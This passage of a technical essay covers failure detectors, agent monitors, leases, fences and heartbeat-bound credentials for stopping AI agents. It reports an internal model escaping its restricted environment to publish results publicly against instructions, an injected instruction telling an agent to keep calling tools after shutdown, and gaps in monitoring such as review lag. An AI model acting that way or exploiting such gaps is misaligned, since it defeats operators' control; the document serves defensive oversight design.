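The same reasoning works for any Δ. If false suspicions continued forever, the timer would eventually exceed η + Δ, after which no more could occur. The monitor detects every crash, because a crashed agent's heartbeats stop and the timer is always finite. *A Case Study on Parametric Verification of Failure Detectors* (Tran, Konnov and Widder, 2021) uses a proof tool to verify Chandra and Toueg's version for all values of the unknown limits on message delay and relative speed. The paper first proves that if the method is correct for two processes, it is correct for any number, so the result covers groups of agents of any size.

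The fifth mistake is the last one, but no observer can know that. If the true limit were 40 seconds and no heartbeat had yet taken more than 20, the monitor would have received the same heartbeats at the same times, and it could still raise a sixth false suspicion. Even a long period without mistakes can't rule this out, because a larger limit always fits the record just as well. An operator therefore can't plan to start trusting the monitor's suspicions after its last mistake.

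In an asynchronous system, a monitor may never stop mistaking working agents for failed ones, even if it lengthens the timeout after each mistake. One heartbeat could take 40 seconds, a later one 80 and another 160, each arriving after the current timeout has expired.

In a partially synchronous system whose limit holds only after GST, the timer may grow far too long before GST. If the network has twelve outages before then, each longer than the timer at that point, the timer reaches 4,096 seconds. After GST, the monitor could take over an hour to notice a crash, even though the network delivers every message within 20 seconds.

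One remedy is to let the timer shrink again. Chen and colleagues suggest recalculating the settings from the losses and delays of the most recent heartbeats, so that the monitor adjusts to busy and quiet times of day. However, a quiet period can make the timer too short for the next slow message, so the proof that mistakes eventually end no longer applies.

### Degrees of suspicion

A monitor can also report how suspicious a silence is and let other programs decide what to do about it. Hayashibara and colleagues call this an accrual failure detector, because the level of suspicion builds up (accrues) while an agent stays silent. Their version calculates

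φ = −log₁₀ P(t)

where t is the time since the last heartbeat and P(t) is the estimated probability that a healthy agent's next heartbeat takes longer than t to come. The monitor estimates P from the gaps between recent heartbeats (the last 1,000 in most of their tests), and assumes that the gaps follow a normal distribution.

The table shows how long a silence must last to reach each level when heartbeats arrive one second apart on average. The gaps between heartbeats have a standard deviation of 0.2 seconds on the steady network and 1 second on the unsteady one.

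| φ | Chance that a healthy agent is silent this long | Steady network | Unsteady network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1.26 s | 2.28 s |
| 2 | 1% | 1.47 s | 2.33 s + 1.00 s = 3.33 s |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.62 s | 4.09 s |

φ = 3 means that one gap in a thousand is at least this long even when the agent is healthy, not that there is a 99.9% chance the agent has crashed. An agent that sends a heartbeat every second produces 86,400 gaps a day, so a monitor with a threshold of 3 would falsely suspect it about 86 times a day. If the agent crashes once a month, almost every suspicion is false.

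The normal distribution is also a weak point, because it makes a gap as long as the two-minute silence in the week-long test practically impossible. The gaps between heartbeats in that test had a standard deviation of about 0.1 seconds, so the silence was over a thousand standard deviations long.

Even so, the detector balanced speed against mistakes about as well as Chen and colleagues' adaptive method on the same recorded heartbeats. It did slightly better when set to detect crashes quickly, and slightly worse when set to avoid mistakes. Mistakes became much rarer as the threshold rose from 0.5 to 2, and again between 8 and 12, where the monitor began to wait long enough to miss one heartbeat without suspecting a crash. Neither machine crashed during the test, so the detection times were calculated rather than measured.

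Apache Pekko, an open-source toolkit for distributed programs, still uses the formula in its *PhiAccrualFailureDetector*, with an adjustable threshold. Hayashibara and colleagues acknowledge that the formula doesn't get around the impossibility results, since no deterministic program can provide an accrual detector in every asynchronous system either.

### Counting heartbeats without a timer

*Heartbeat* (Aguilera, Chen and Toueg, 1997) describes a failure detector that uses no timeouts. The detector counts the heartbeats it receives from each neighbouring program. A neighbour's count grows without limit if the neighbour keeps running, and eventually stops growing if it crashes. The detector needs no upper limit on message delay, as long as the network eventually delivers a message that the sender keeps repeating.

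The heartbeat counter solves a problem from reliable broadcast, where worker A could never safely stop resending a stop order that sub-agent D had not acknowledged. A now resends the order only when D's count has risen since the last copy, and stops permanently once D acknowledges it.

Suppose the count is 40 when A sends the first copy. If D then crashes and the count stops at 57, A sends at most 17 more copies. A never has to decide whether D is dead, because it sends another copy only when the count rises. If D is still running, the count keeps rising and A keeps sending, so eventually a copy reaches D and an acknowledgement comes back.

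Aguilera and colleagues call such a protocol quiescent, meaning only that it eventually stops sending messages. A controller needs a stronger form of quiescence from a stopped group of agents. The heartbeats themselves continue forever, but many protocols can share them.

*On Quiescent Reliable Communication* (Aguilera, Chen and Toueg, 2000) proves that without a failure detector, no protocol can both guarantee delivery between working programs and eventually stop sending, even if the network loses only a finite number of messages. Among detectors that output lists of suspects, the weakest that suffices is the eventually perfect one, which nobody can build in an asynchronous system. The counter avoids this problem because its output, unlike a list of suspects, can grow without limit. This growth is harmless in practice, since a 64-bit counter that went up every nanosecond would last more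 than 500 years.

A controller can't use the counter to decide when to replace an agent. If D's count has stood at 57 for an hour, D may have crashed, or heartbeat 58 may still be on its way. A rule such as "replace D after an hour" turns the counter back into a timeout, with the same risk of false suspicion. For consensus, Aguilera and colleagues use the counter together with a second detector that lists suspects. The counter also doesn't let every program shut down completely. D has to stay ready to acknowledge further copies of the order, since the network may have lost its earlier acknowledgements.

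### What a heartbeat shows about an AI agent

These detectors look for crashes, in which a program stops permanently. An AI agent can also hang, repeat itself or do the wrong thing, and whether its heartbeats then stop depends on which part of the software sends them.

In the simplest arrangement, the host process, the ordinary program that runs the agent, sends heartbeats from a background thread. These heartbeats show that the process is running and that the network is delivering its messages, but they continue even if a model call never returns, B keeps retrying the same failing command, or B deletes the wrong files.

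A developer can instead have the agent's loop send a heartbeat each time a model call or tool call finishes. These heartbeats stop when a call hangs, but they also stop during a long call that is going well. The designer no longer chooses η, because it is as long as the agent's current step. The timer has to cover the longest legitimate step plus the message delay.

If the loop reports only at the end of each turn, the timer has to be much longer. Based on Anthropic's figures for Claude Code, even a 45-minute timer would flag at least one turn in a thousand as failed when every agent was healthy.

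Adaptive detectors don't remove this difficulty. Suppose an agent's steps take 10 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 10 seconds. Under the normal distribution, a tool call as long as the 53-second stall in *EdgeAgent* gives a φ of about 5, so only one healthy step in 100,000 should take this long. But an agent might run a large test suite that takes this long every hour. Since the runtime makes the tool calls, it can set a separate time limit for each tool. If the model's output arrives in pieces, the runtime can also send a heartbeat for each piece, which makes it possible to distinguish a long answer from a dead connection once the first piece has arrived.

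Heartbeats can also report task progress, such as the number of files converted or tests passed. Reported progress stops when an agent is busy but stuck, but also when it spends an hour reading code before making a correct one-line change. The count is more trustworthy if a test runner or the tool gateway keeps it, since an agent may report progress that it hasn't made.

| Heartbeat sent by | Stops when | Continues when | What the timer must cover |
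|---|---|---|---|
| Host process | The process crashes or the network fails | A call hangs, or the agent repeats itself | Heartbeat interval plus message delay |
| Agent loop | A call hangs or takes a long time | The agent repeats useless steps | Longest legitimate step plus message delay |
| Task progress | The agent gets nowhere, or the task has a long quiet stage | The agent makes progress on the wrong task | Longest quiet stage of the task plus message delay |

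Using several kinds of heartbeat together narrows down the cause. If B's process heartbeats arrive but its loop heartbeats have stopped, B is probably in a long or stuck call. If both have stopped, the likely causes are a crash or a network failure. If B's loop is active but its progress count hasn't changed for an hour, someone should look at what B is doing. None of these heartbeats shows that B is doing the right thing, because an agent that steadily deletes the wrong files can keep all three going.

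### The cost of a false suspicion

Chandra and Toueg designed their protocols so that a false suspicion causes only delay. The suspected program remains a full member of the group, and the others must still deliver its messages. An operator who starts a replacement when agent B is suspected takes a larger risk, because B may still be running. B and its replacement may then both convert the same files, which wastes money, or, worse, both make the same payment.

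When Isis, an older toolkit for distributed programs, suspected that a program had crashed, it forced the program to crash so that the suspicion became true. A mistaken suspicion crashed a working program, and Chandra and Toueg note that Isis needed timeouts of more than 10 seconds for this reason.

How long to wait depends on how much harm the response does when the suspicion is wrong. Suppose a false suspicion wastes 20 minutes on duplicated work, while waiting longer after a real crash only adds idle time. Lengthening the detection time from 3 seconds to 60 then adds 57 seconds per real crash, or 19 minutes over 20 crashes, so the longer wait saves time overall if it prevents even one false suspicion in that period. This calculation doesn't work for payments or deletions, where one duplicate may do more harm than any amount of waiting.

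An accrual detector lets the controller use a different threshold for each response. Hayashibara and colleagues describe a master program that hands out jobs to workers. At a low level of suspicion that a worker has failed, the master stops sending it new jobs. At a moderate level, the master cancels the worker's unfinished jobs and gives them to other workers. At a high level, it removes the worker from its list and frees the resources.

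For AI agents, the first response is easy to reverse, so it can come after a few seconds of silence. Reassigning jobs is riskier, because the order to cancel them travels over the same network that may have delayed B's heartbeats, so B could keep working for some time after its replacement has started. A controller can reassign a document search early, since running it twice does little harm, but it should wait to reassign a payment until it knows B can no longer make it.

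False suspicions that are rare for one agent become common in a large group. If a monitor falsely suspects each agent once a month, an operator with 300 agents sees about ten false suspicions a day. The operator may be able to handle ten replacements a day, but a single network fault can delay the heartbeats of many agents at once, and replacing those agents adds traffic to a network that is already slow.

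## Monitoring what agents do when reports arrive late

Heartbeats don't show whether an agent is doing the right thing, so the operator also needs a monitor that judges the agent's actions. A blocking monitor has to approve each tool call before the gateway lets it take effect. An after-the-fact monitor reviews a report of each call while the agent keeps working.

### Approving calls in advance

With a blocking monitor, the gateway in the example system holds each of worker B's calls and sends it to the monitor for approval. At the usual message speed, the answer takes 1.1 seconds, which is 50 milliseconds each way plus 1 second for the monitor to judge the call. If both messages are slow, it takes 41 seconds. In either case, the gateway lets no call through until the monitor approves it. This safety property holds even in an asynchronous system.

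Delay slows the work instead. If B needs the result of each call before it can choose the next, slow messages cut its pace from 7,200 calls an hour to about 87. If the calls don't depend on each other, B can keep issuing two a second, with about 82 waiting at the gateway at any moment. If the monitor crashes, B's work stops.

A timeout on approvals can undo the guarantee. If the gateway allows any call that has waited 5 seconds, an unapproved call goes through whenever an answer takes longer, so safety depends on a delay bound. If the gateway refuses the call after 5 seconds, the guarantee still holds, but the gateway also blocks calls from B that the monitor would have approved.

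An approval can also be out of date when it arrives. Suppose the monitor approves a payment at noon, the approval takes 20 seconds to arrive, and a stop order reaches the gateway first. The gateway has to check again for a stop order before it releases the payment. It also has to hold back every call, including those an agent issues in parallel, and some agent software fails to do this.

### Reviewing calls afterwards

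An after-the-fact monitor costs the agent no time, but some calls take effect before anyone has judged them. Their number is

exposed calls = calls per second × review lag in seconds

where the lag runs from the call's effect to the monitor's verdict. At 2 calls a second and a lag of 45 seconds, B always has 90 unreviewed calls behind it. With a blocking monitor and the same lag, 90 calls would be waiting at the gateway without having had any effect.

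B also keeps working after a bad verdict until the gateway receives an order to refuse its calls. If that order takes 20 seconds to arrive, another 40 calls get through, for a total of 130.

The formula gives a fixed number only if the monitor keeps up. Suppose it judges one call at a time and takes a second for each, while B makes two calls a second. After an hour, 3,600 calls are unreviewed, and the monitor is judging calls made half an hour earlier. The number is also not fixed under eventual delivery, which guarantees that every report reaches the monitor but sets no limit on the delay. Nobody can say how many calls will take effect before a report arrives.

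Some harm becomes visible only over several calls. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) points out that each step of a long task can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome that nobody would approve. For example, an agent may delete old log files one at a time, each deletion acceptable by itself, until the machine has no logs left. A blocking monitor that keeps a record of earlier calls can stop the call that completes the pattern, but the earlier deletions will already have happened.

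A designer can also combine the two arrangements by allowing B a fixed number of unreviewed calls at a time. The gateway counts these calls and holds the next one when the count reaches, say, 20. No more than 20 unreviewed calls can then take effect, however late the reviews are.

| Arrangement | Unreviewed calls that can take effect | B's pace at a 45-second lag | If reviews stop coming |
|---|---|---|---|
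| Blocking | 0 | Each call takes effect 45 s late | Work halts at once |
| At most 20 unreviewed | 20 | 20 calls every 45 s | Work halts after 20 calls |
| After the fact | 90 | 2 calls a second | Exposure grows by 2 calls a second |

B would need an allowance of 90 to work at full speed with this lag. The limit can also differ by type of call, so that payments and deletions wait for approval while document searches go ahead.

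### Review lags at AI laboratories

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both described monitors for their own agents but published few figures on how quickly those monitors work.

OpenAI's July post describes an internal model built to work on its own for long periods. After the model took unwanted actions during limited internal use, OpenAI paused access and added a monitor that follows the whole session. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI does not report how much time passes between an action and a pause.

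In one of the incidents, OpenAI had told the model to post its results from a public benchmark only to Slack, the company's internal chat. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment and then published them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. If a monitor had detected the early attempts within a few minutes, it could have paused the session before anything became public. Once the results were public, pausing the model could not make them private again. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six successive record-setting entries cited it.

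OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) gives target times for issuing and responding to alerts. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass possible problems to slower automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

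If both steps took the full 30 minutes, an agent as fast as B could make 7,200 calls before the pause. The first 30 minutes also start only when the system surfaces the concern, which may be some time after the action. Both 30-minute figures are targets, and OpenAI has not published measured times alongside them. It estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models do.

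Anthropic uses both arrangements, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In its internal tests, a classifier checks for attempts to escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags an action, it stops the tool call from running, ends the task and alerts a person. This prevents the effects of the actions the classifier recognises, provided that no call runs before the classifier has checked it.

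For most other internal use of its frontier agents, Anthropic relies on offline monitoring, which reviews activity afterwards. It does not state the lag for either kind of monitoring. Before the security incidents it disclosed that summer, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but it generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts after the fact. Faster review would not help with transcripts outside the sample, because nobody reviews them.

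### Combining reports from several machines

So far, every call has gone through one gateway. Suppose instead that payments go through two gateways in different data centres and the controller runs on a third machine. The operator wants to check the rule "no payment more than 10 seconds after the stop order". The controller's machine records the order and the gateways record the payments, so no machine can check the rule from its own records.

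Checking a running system against a precisely stated rule is called runtime verification. Henry, Jéron and colleagues (2024), in *Distributed Monitoring of Timed Properties*, give a method for doing this across several machines when messages have no delay bound. Each machine has a local monitor, and each clock is always within ε seconds of a reference clock. The method works as follows:

1. Each local monitor timestamps the events on its own machine, using its own clock.
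2. It sends these events to the other monitors in the order in which they happened.
3. A monitor that is checking a rule notes the latest timestamp it has received from each of the other machines, along with the current time on its own clock. It takes the earliest of these and subtracts ε. The result is a cut-off time, and the monitor has received every event that happened before it.
4. The monitor works out every possible history up to the cut-off. Events on one machine keep their order, but events on different machines may have happened in either order if their timestamps differ by 2ε or less.
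5. If every possible history guarantees that the rule will hold, the verdict is "satisfied". If every possible history has already broken the rule, the verdict is "violated". Otherwise, the verdict is "not yet known".

Henry and colleagues also distinguish the case where the rule is guaranteed to hold in some possible histories and has already been broken in others. Later reports can't determine whether the rule holds, so the monitor gives a final verdict of "inconclusive".

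A verdict of "satisfied" or "violated" is provably correct and final, however late the messages are. The monitor also provably reaches one of these verdicts eventually if moving each event by up to 2ε would not change the answer, where ε is the maximum timestamp error. The margin is 2ε because a timestamp can be off by ε, and the monitor must allow for another ε on either side of the timestamp.

The proofs assume that no message is lost, that messages between two monitors arrive in order, and that every monitor eventually sends another report. Henry and colleagues had not implemented the method, so its speed on a real system is unknown.

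### Payments close to the deadline

Suppose each clock is within 0.25 seconds of the reference clock, so two clocks differ by at most 0.5 seconds. The controller's monitor stamps the stop order at 12:00:00, and a gateway's monitor stamps a payment at 12:00:10.2. The timestamps put the payment 0.2 seconds past the 10-second limit, but the true gap could be between 9.7 and 10.7 seconds, so the payment may have been in time.

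| Payment's timestamp | True time since the order | Verdict on this payment |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 12:00:09.5 | 10 s at most | Allowed |
| After 12:00:09.5, up to 12:00:10.5 | Could be 10 s or less, or more than 10 s | Undecided |
| After 12:00:10.5 | More than 10 s | Violation |

More accurate clocks help with a payment in the middle row, but waiting longer does not, because both timestamps have already arrived. If each clock were within 0.01 seconds of the reference, only payments stamped between 12:00:09.98 and 12:00:10.02 would be in doubt.

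The operator can avoid the undecided cases by having the gateways refuse payments once their own clocks read more than 9.5 seconds after the order's timestamp. Every payment they let through is then certain to be in time, but they will also refuse some that would have been in time. This works only if the order reaches the gateways within those 9.5 seconds. If it takes 20 seconds, a gateway may let through a payment at 12:00:15 because it has not yet received the order, and the monitor can only report the violation afterwards.

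If a rule forbids payments after the gateway has recorded the stop order, it is always possible to determine whether a payment broke the rule, because the gateway records both events in sequence. But the rule doesn't limit how long payments can continue after the stop order is sent.

The 10-second rule also has no end date, so the monitor can never report it as permanently satisfied. Even if no late payment has occurred by midnight, one could occur the next day. The operator can instead check a limited period, for example by asking whether any payment took effect between 10 seconds and 5 minutes after the order.

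### A missing report and an empty one

Suppose that by 12:10 the controller's monitor has received nothing from the first gateway since a report stamped 12:00:08. The gateway may have made no payments since then, or its reports may be stuck in the network. The cut-off is 12:00:07.75, so the monitor can't tell whether a payment took effect at 12:00:30. Waiting longer without receiving a new report does not change the cut-off.

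Suppose the gateway's monitor sends an empty report, stamped 12:06:00, to show that there have been no further events. Because messages arrive in order and none are lost, a report of any earlier payment would have arrived first. If the second gateway has sent a similar report, the cut-off moves to 12:05:59.75. The 5-minute period has ended by then, so the monitor can give the verdict "satisfied". The verdict would be the same even if the empty reports took until the next day to arrive.

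An empty report therefore gives more information than a heartbeat, because it also shows that no payment went through before its timestamp.

This reasoning fails if a report can disappear without trace. Henry and colleagues suggest numbering the messages. A monitor that receives report 42 without report 41 can then detect that one is missing and doesn't move the cut-off past the gap. However, numbering reveals a loss only when a later report arrives.

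A machine that stops reporting can delay the verdict for all the others, because the cut-off depends on the machine whose latest report is oldest. If the second gateway's monitor crashes at 12:00:03, the cut-off stays just before that time forever. If the first gateway then reported a payment at 12:00:30, which is too late, the method would still not declare a violation.

The general method waits because some rules depend on events whose reports may not have arrived yet. If the rule allowed payments after a "resume" order, a late report of that order could show that the payment was allowed. Under the simple 10-second rule, no missing report could change the verdict, so a designer can have the monitor raise the alarm as soon as it has the two timestamps.

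### Unfinished verdicts take up memory

A monitor that waits for late reports has to store the ones that have already arrived. Danielsson and Sánchez (2023), in *Decentralized Stream Runtime Verification for Timed Asynchronous Networks*, work out how much memory this takes. In their model, the machines share a nearly synchronised clock and work in rounds, which might last tens of seconds. Each machine produces a stream of values, one per round, and the monitors combine these streams using equations. Messages can take any length of time to arrive, but they arrive in order, without loss or duplication, and no machine crashes.

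To enforce a spending limit on the whole group of agents, for example, a monitor could add up the payments through both gateways:

total in round k = total in round k − 1 + payments at gateway 1 in round k + payments at gateway 2 in round k

If gateway 2's figure for round 100 is late, the monitor can't finish the total for round 100 or any later round. It keeps the unfinished sums until the figure arrives. Danielsson and Sánchez prove that the monitors eventually compute every value and that delays never change the result.

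The memory a monitor needs depends on how late reports can arrive. With 10-second rounds and a delay bound of 20 seconds, the monitor stores only two or three unfinished totals at a time. If a report takes a day, the monitor stores 8,640. With no delay bound, no fixed amount of memory is certain to be enough. A bound on delay also bounds memory, provided that the equations don't look indefinitely far into the future and that streams that depend on each other are on the same machine.

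The bound can vary over time because the memory needed depends only on the messages still required to compute the unfinished values. Danielsson and Sánchez tested this with recorded data, mostly from smart buildings, and simulated network delays. In one test, every value took 4 rounds to compute when delays were constant. A simulated network failure raised the longest time to 102 rounds, but the median stayed at 4, and the monitors caught up once the network recovered.

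Sometimes the monitor doesn't need the missing value. If the spending limit is $1,000 and gateway 1 alone has reported payments of $1,200, the group is over the limit whatever gateway 2 reports. Danielsson and Sánchez allow for such shortcuts, which they call simplifiers, and note that simplifiers never delay or change a result.

An operator can also calculate the longest delay a monitor can handle from its available memory. A monitor with room for 1,000 unfinished rounds of 10 seconds can handle reports up to about two and three-quarter hours late. If the delay lasts longer, either the monitor has to discard some unfinished totals without giving a verdict on them, or the gateways have to hold back further payments until the missing reports arrive.

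## Permissions that expire unless renewed

Even when a monitor judges worker B correctly, the order to refuse B's calls can get stuck in the network. A lease removes the need for that order. The controller gives B permission to make tool calls for a short time, say 30 seconds, and B has to keep asking to renew it. To stop B, the controller stops renewing the permission, which then expires.

*Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposed the method for computers that keep local copies of files from a shared server. A workstation with a 10-second lease on a file can read its own copy for 10 seconds without contacting the server. During that time, the server accepts no change to the file unless the workstation approves. If the workstation crashes or the network fails, the server waits until the lease runs out and then accepts the change.

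The proof that no stop order can guarantee a deadline doesn't apply here, because an agent on a lease stops when it receives nothing.

### How long a lease can last

B's runtime handles the lease in four steps:

1. It notes the time on its own clock and sends the controller a renewal request.
2. If the controller is willing, it replies with a grant of L seconds that names the request.
3. The runtime sets the end of the lease to L seconds after it sent that request.
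4. Before each tool call, it compares its clock with the end of the lease and makes no call if the time has passed.

Suppose the clock's rate is wrong by at most a fraction ρ. In t real seconds it counts at least (1 − ρ)t seconds, so it takes at most L/(1 − ρ) real seconds to count to L. The controller can't grant a request before B sends it. B's permission therefore ends within L/(1 − ρ) real seconds of the last grant.

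With L = 30 seconds and ρ = 0.0001, the limit is 30.003 seconds, long enough for B to make about 60 more calls. A clock ten times less accurate would raise the limit only to 30.03 seconds.

Message delay does not appear in the formula. If a grant takes 40 seconds to arrive, the lease has already ended. If the runtime counted from the grant's arrival instead, B could work for another 30 seconds, until 70 seconds after the controller issued the grant. Any further delay would let B work that much later, so there would be no bound on when it stops.

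Gray and Cheriton likewise shorten the holder's lease by the grant's delivery time and an allowance for clock error. They also point out that a holder with a slow clock may use a lease that has ended, and a grantor with a fast clock may treat a lease as over too early. The opposite errors are safe and only cause extra renewals. In the example system, the controller should wait 30.006 seconds on its own clock before it gives B's work to a replacement, since its clock may be fast and B's slow.

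The design now relies on an assumption about clocks instead of one about message delay. *The Timed Asynchronous Distributed System Model* (Cristian and Fetzer, 1999) defines a model that fits this design. Messages can be lost or arbitrarily late, but every running machine has a clock whose rate error stays below a known maximum. The clocks don't have to show the same time. When Cristian and Fetzer corrected two workstation clocks for their usual error, the clocks drifted apart by at most about a microsecond per second for over two days, about a hundredth of the ρ used here. The assumption can still fail in ordinary use. For example, some operating-system clocks stop while a machine is suspended, so a lease timed on one of them lasts longer than it should.

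### A valid check followed by a pause

Suppose B's runtime checks the lease a tenth of a second before it expires and finds it valid. Before the runtime can send a payment, the operating system suspends the process for 40 seconds. When the process resumes, its next instruction sends the payment, almost 40 seconds after the lease expired. The clock was accurate, and the check was correct when the runtime made it. Another check just before sending would not prevent this, because the pause could come after that check too. A 20-second network delay in delivering the payment request to the gateway would have the same effect.

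A fence moves the check to the place where the effect happens. The controller numbers its permissions, and every call carries the number of the permission it relies on:

1. B holds permission 33 and falls silent.
2. The controller waits out B's lease, then tells the gateway to refuse any number below 34 and waits for confirmation.
3. The controller gives permission 34 to a replacement worker, E.
4. B wakes up and sends its payment with number 33, and the gateway refuses it.

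Without the instruction in step 2, the gateway would not receive number 34 until E's first call, and it could accept B's late payment before then.

This instruction is itself a message, so it may arrive late. The delay is harmless when the controller is replacing B, because E can't start until the gateway confirms. But if the controller is only stopping B, B can keep making calls until the instruction arrives. The gateway can avoid this by holding the lease on B's behalf. It requests renewal from the controller every few seconds, and refuses B's calls once 30 seconds have passed since the gateway's last successful request. A pause in B then has no effect on when the lease expires or whether the gateway enforces it.

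The gateway could also pause between its own check and the effect. A database can prevent this problem for permission numbers by comparing the number and making the change in one indivisible step, but it can't do the same with a clock, because time passes between reading the clock and completing the change. Fences also work only where the receiving service checks them. If B can reach an outside email service directly, that service will accept B's message whatever its permission number.

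### Watchdogs and perfect failure detection

A hardware watchdog is a timer that resets or switches off a machine unless the software keeps restarting the timer. It works even when the software has frozen and the network is down. Ganssle recounts in *Great Watchdog Timers For Embedded Systems* that the lunar probe Clementine flew without an active one. Staff on Earth had to notice each software failure and send a reset by radio, which they did about 16 times. During the next failure, the probe lost its fuel and the mission ended. The software team later wished they had used the watchdog, but noted that a simple one might not have caught this failure.

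Watchdogs usually restart a machine to get it working again, as CentOS's *About external watchdogs* explains for software in vehicles. If the controller is stopping an agent, that agent must therefore have no valid lease after the restart.

*Perfect failure detection in timed asynchronous systems* (Fetzer, 2003) shows that a failure detector can be perfect (no missed crashes and no false suspicions) even when message delay has no limit. The result assumes that each computer can measure time intervals with a known maximum error and has a watchdog that crashes it unless the software regularly updates the watchdog. An earlier version, *Enforcing perfect failure detection* (2001), describes a working system built from off-the-shelf hardware and software.

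It has been proven that no program can tell a slow computer from a crashed one. The detector doesn't have to, because the watchdog makes sure that any computer the detector suspects has really crashed. Isis also forced suspects to crash, but a watchdog can do this without a message reaching them.

In the example system, B's runtime could restart a 5-second watchdog only after checking that B's lease is still valid. In the worst case, the runtime checks the lease just before it expires, pauses, and restarts the watchdog when it wakes. The pause can last at most 5 seconds before the watchdog fires, and the restart gives B at most 5 more. B's machine therefore goes down within about 40 seconds of the last grant, after which the controller can safely treat B as crashed.

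The watchdog will also take down a healthy machine that has only lost contact, along with everything else running on it. It can't recall requests that B sent before the crash, so the gateway still needs a fence.

### Heartbeats as permission

Agents often prove their authority to outside services with a token, a signed credential that the service checks on each request. In *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, Subramanian and Sengupta (2026) of Accenture Labs point out that cancelling a token early is extremely hard or impossible if a service can check it without contacting anyone. One of their suggestions is a token that agents must refresh every five minutes, which is in effect a lease, though B could make 600 calls in that time.

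Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, a single-author preprint from the security company SentinelOne, shortens the time to seconds. The paper starts from an orchestrator whose 50 sub-agents hold tokens valid for an hour. If the operator shuts down the orchestrator, the sub-agents can keep changing code until their tokens expire. Deochake makes their credentials depend on heartbeats from the parent agent. These travel in the opposite direction from the heartbeats that a monitor uses to detect crashes, and they act as lease renewals:

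1. The parent divides time into numbered periods of Δₕ seconds, with 10 seconds recommended. In each period it signs the current number and sends the signed heartbeat to its children.
2. When a child wants to make a call, the service sends it a random number. The child signs this number together with its latest heartbeat, so nobody can reuse a recorded reply later.
3. The service checks that the heartbeat is no older than a limit Wₘₐₓ, that the parent signed it, that the child's credential belongs to that parent, and that the child's own signature is valid.

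The service needs only its own clock and the parent's public key, stored beforehand. The parent can stop all its children by no longer signing heartbeats. Deochake also proposes stopping a single child by no longer sending it heartbeats. However, all of a parent's children receive the same heartbeat, so the excluded child could get a copy from a sibling and keep running.

The stated bound on how long children can keep working after the parent stops is

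Wₘₐₓ + Δₕ + ε

where ε is the largest difference between the parent's clock and the service's clock. With a 30-second limit, 10-second periods and a 1-second clock difference, the bound is 41 seconds, or about 82 calls by B. If the clocks agree and the parent stops one second into a period, the service accepts its last heartbeat for the rest of that period and the next three, which is 39 seconds. Because the heartbeat's age counts from the period in which the parent signed it, late delivery can't extend this time.

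#### Clocks and depth

The clocks in this scheme must show nearly the same time, whereas an ordinary lease only needs clocks that run at nearly the same rate. In Deochake's tests, stopped agents kept access for 40 seconds when the clocks agreed, 50 seconds when the service's clock was 10 seconds behind, and 70 seconds when it was 30 seconds behind. A service whose clock is more than 30 seconds ahead rejects even fresh heartbeats.

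The procedure in the paper does not check for heartbeats dated in the future, although Deochake reports that the software rejected them in a test. With such a check, a service whose clock is 30 seconds behind would also reject the newest heartbeats from a healthy parent.

How long a deeper sub-agent keeps access after a shutdown depends on how many ancestors the service checks. The printed procedure checks only one parent. Suppose the controller shuts down the orchestrator. B loses access within 41 seconds, but it still has its signing key and can keep signing heartbeats for its sub-agent D. If B stops signing when it loses access, D may keep access for another 41 seconds, or 82 in total, but if B never stops signing, D never loses access.

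If the service instead requires a fresh heartbeat from every ancestor, D loses access within the same 41 seconds as B, but the service has more signatures to verify. Deochake states that verification takes more work as depth increases, which suggests that the service checks the whole chain.

#### The experiments

| Test | Stated bound | Measured time until access ended |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat every second | 5 s | 4.68 s |
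| Heartbeat every 2 seconds | 8 s | 7.8 s |
| Heartbeat every 10 seconds | 40 s | 39.2 s |
| Three-level hierarchy | 8 s | 8.16 s |
| 49 agents on four levels | 20 s | 16.0 s |
| Five workers running GPT-4o-mini | 20 s | 11.9 s |

The three-level test slightly exceeded its bound, but Deochake counts it as a pass and does not explain the difference. In the four-level test, agents at the bottom lost access as quickly as those near the top, which is also consistent with the system checking the whole chain.

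The five GPT-4o-mini workers made 48 calls in the 11.9 seconds after the orchestrator died, and none after that. With one-hour tokens, they made 175 calls in the 44.7 seconds the experiment lasted, and their tokens were still valid for almost an hour.

In another test, an injected instruction told an agent to ignore authentication errors and keep calling tools. With only a guardrail inside the agent's own software, it made 20 calls after the shutdown. With the heartbeat check, the agent kept trying, but the service refused all 10 attempts after the last heartbeat expired. GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, but that matters little here because the check is outside the model.

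The checks added 0.71% to the running time of five typical tasks. Verifying one request took about 0.21 milliseconds whether there were 10 agents or 10,000. All tests ran on a single workstation, so they did not measure heartbeat delivery across a real network of 10,000 agents.

Deochake reports a 90-fold improvement over OAuth, the common standard for access tokens, by comparing 40 seconds with a one-hour token. An OAuth token that lasted 40 seconds would limit the damage just as well. The practical advantage of the heartbeat is that the parent signs one message for all its children, while with short-lived tokens each agent needs its own new token. The scheme depends on keeping the parent's signing key in protected hardware, because a thief who copied the key could sign heartbeats until somebody told every service to stop accepting them.

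### Limiting calls instead of time

The faster an agent works, the more damage it can do before its permission expires. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, considers an agent that makes 100 calls a second. If the controller withdraws the agent's permission just after granting a 60-second lease, the agent can still make 6,000 calls before the lease expires. At 10,000 calls a second, it can make 600,000.

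Parakhin, a data engineer at the identity-management company Okta, proposes a permission that covers a fixed number of calls, n. After n calls the agent must request a new permission, which the controller can refuse in order to stop the agent. If the agent has used k calls when the controller decides to stop it, it can make at most n − k more. This limit holds however fast the agent makes calls and requires no assumptions about clocks or message delay, provided the gateway counts the calls.

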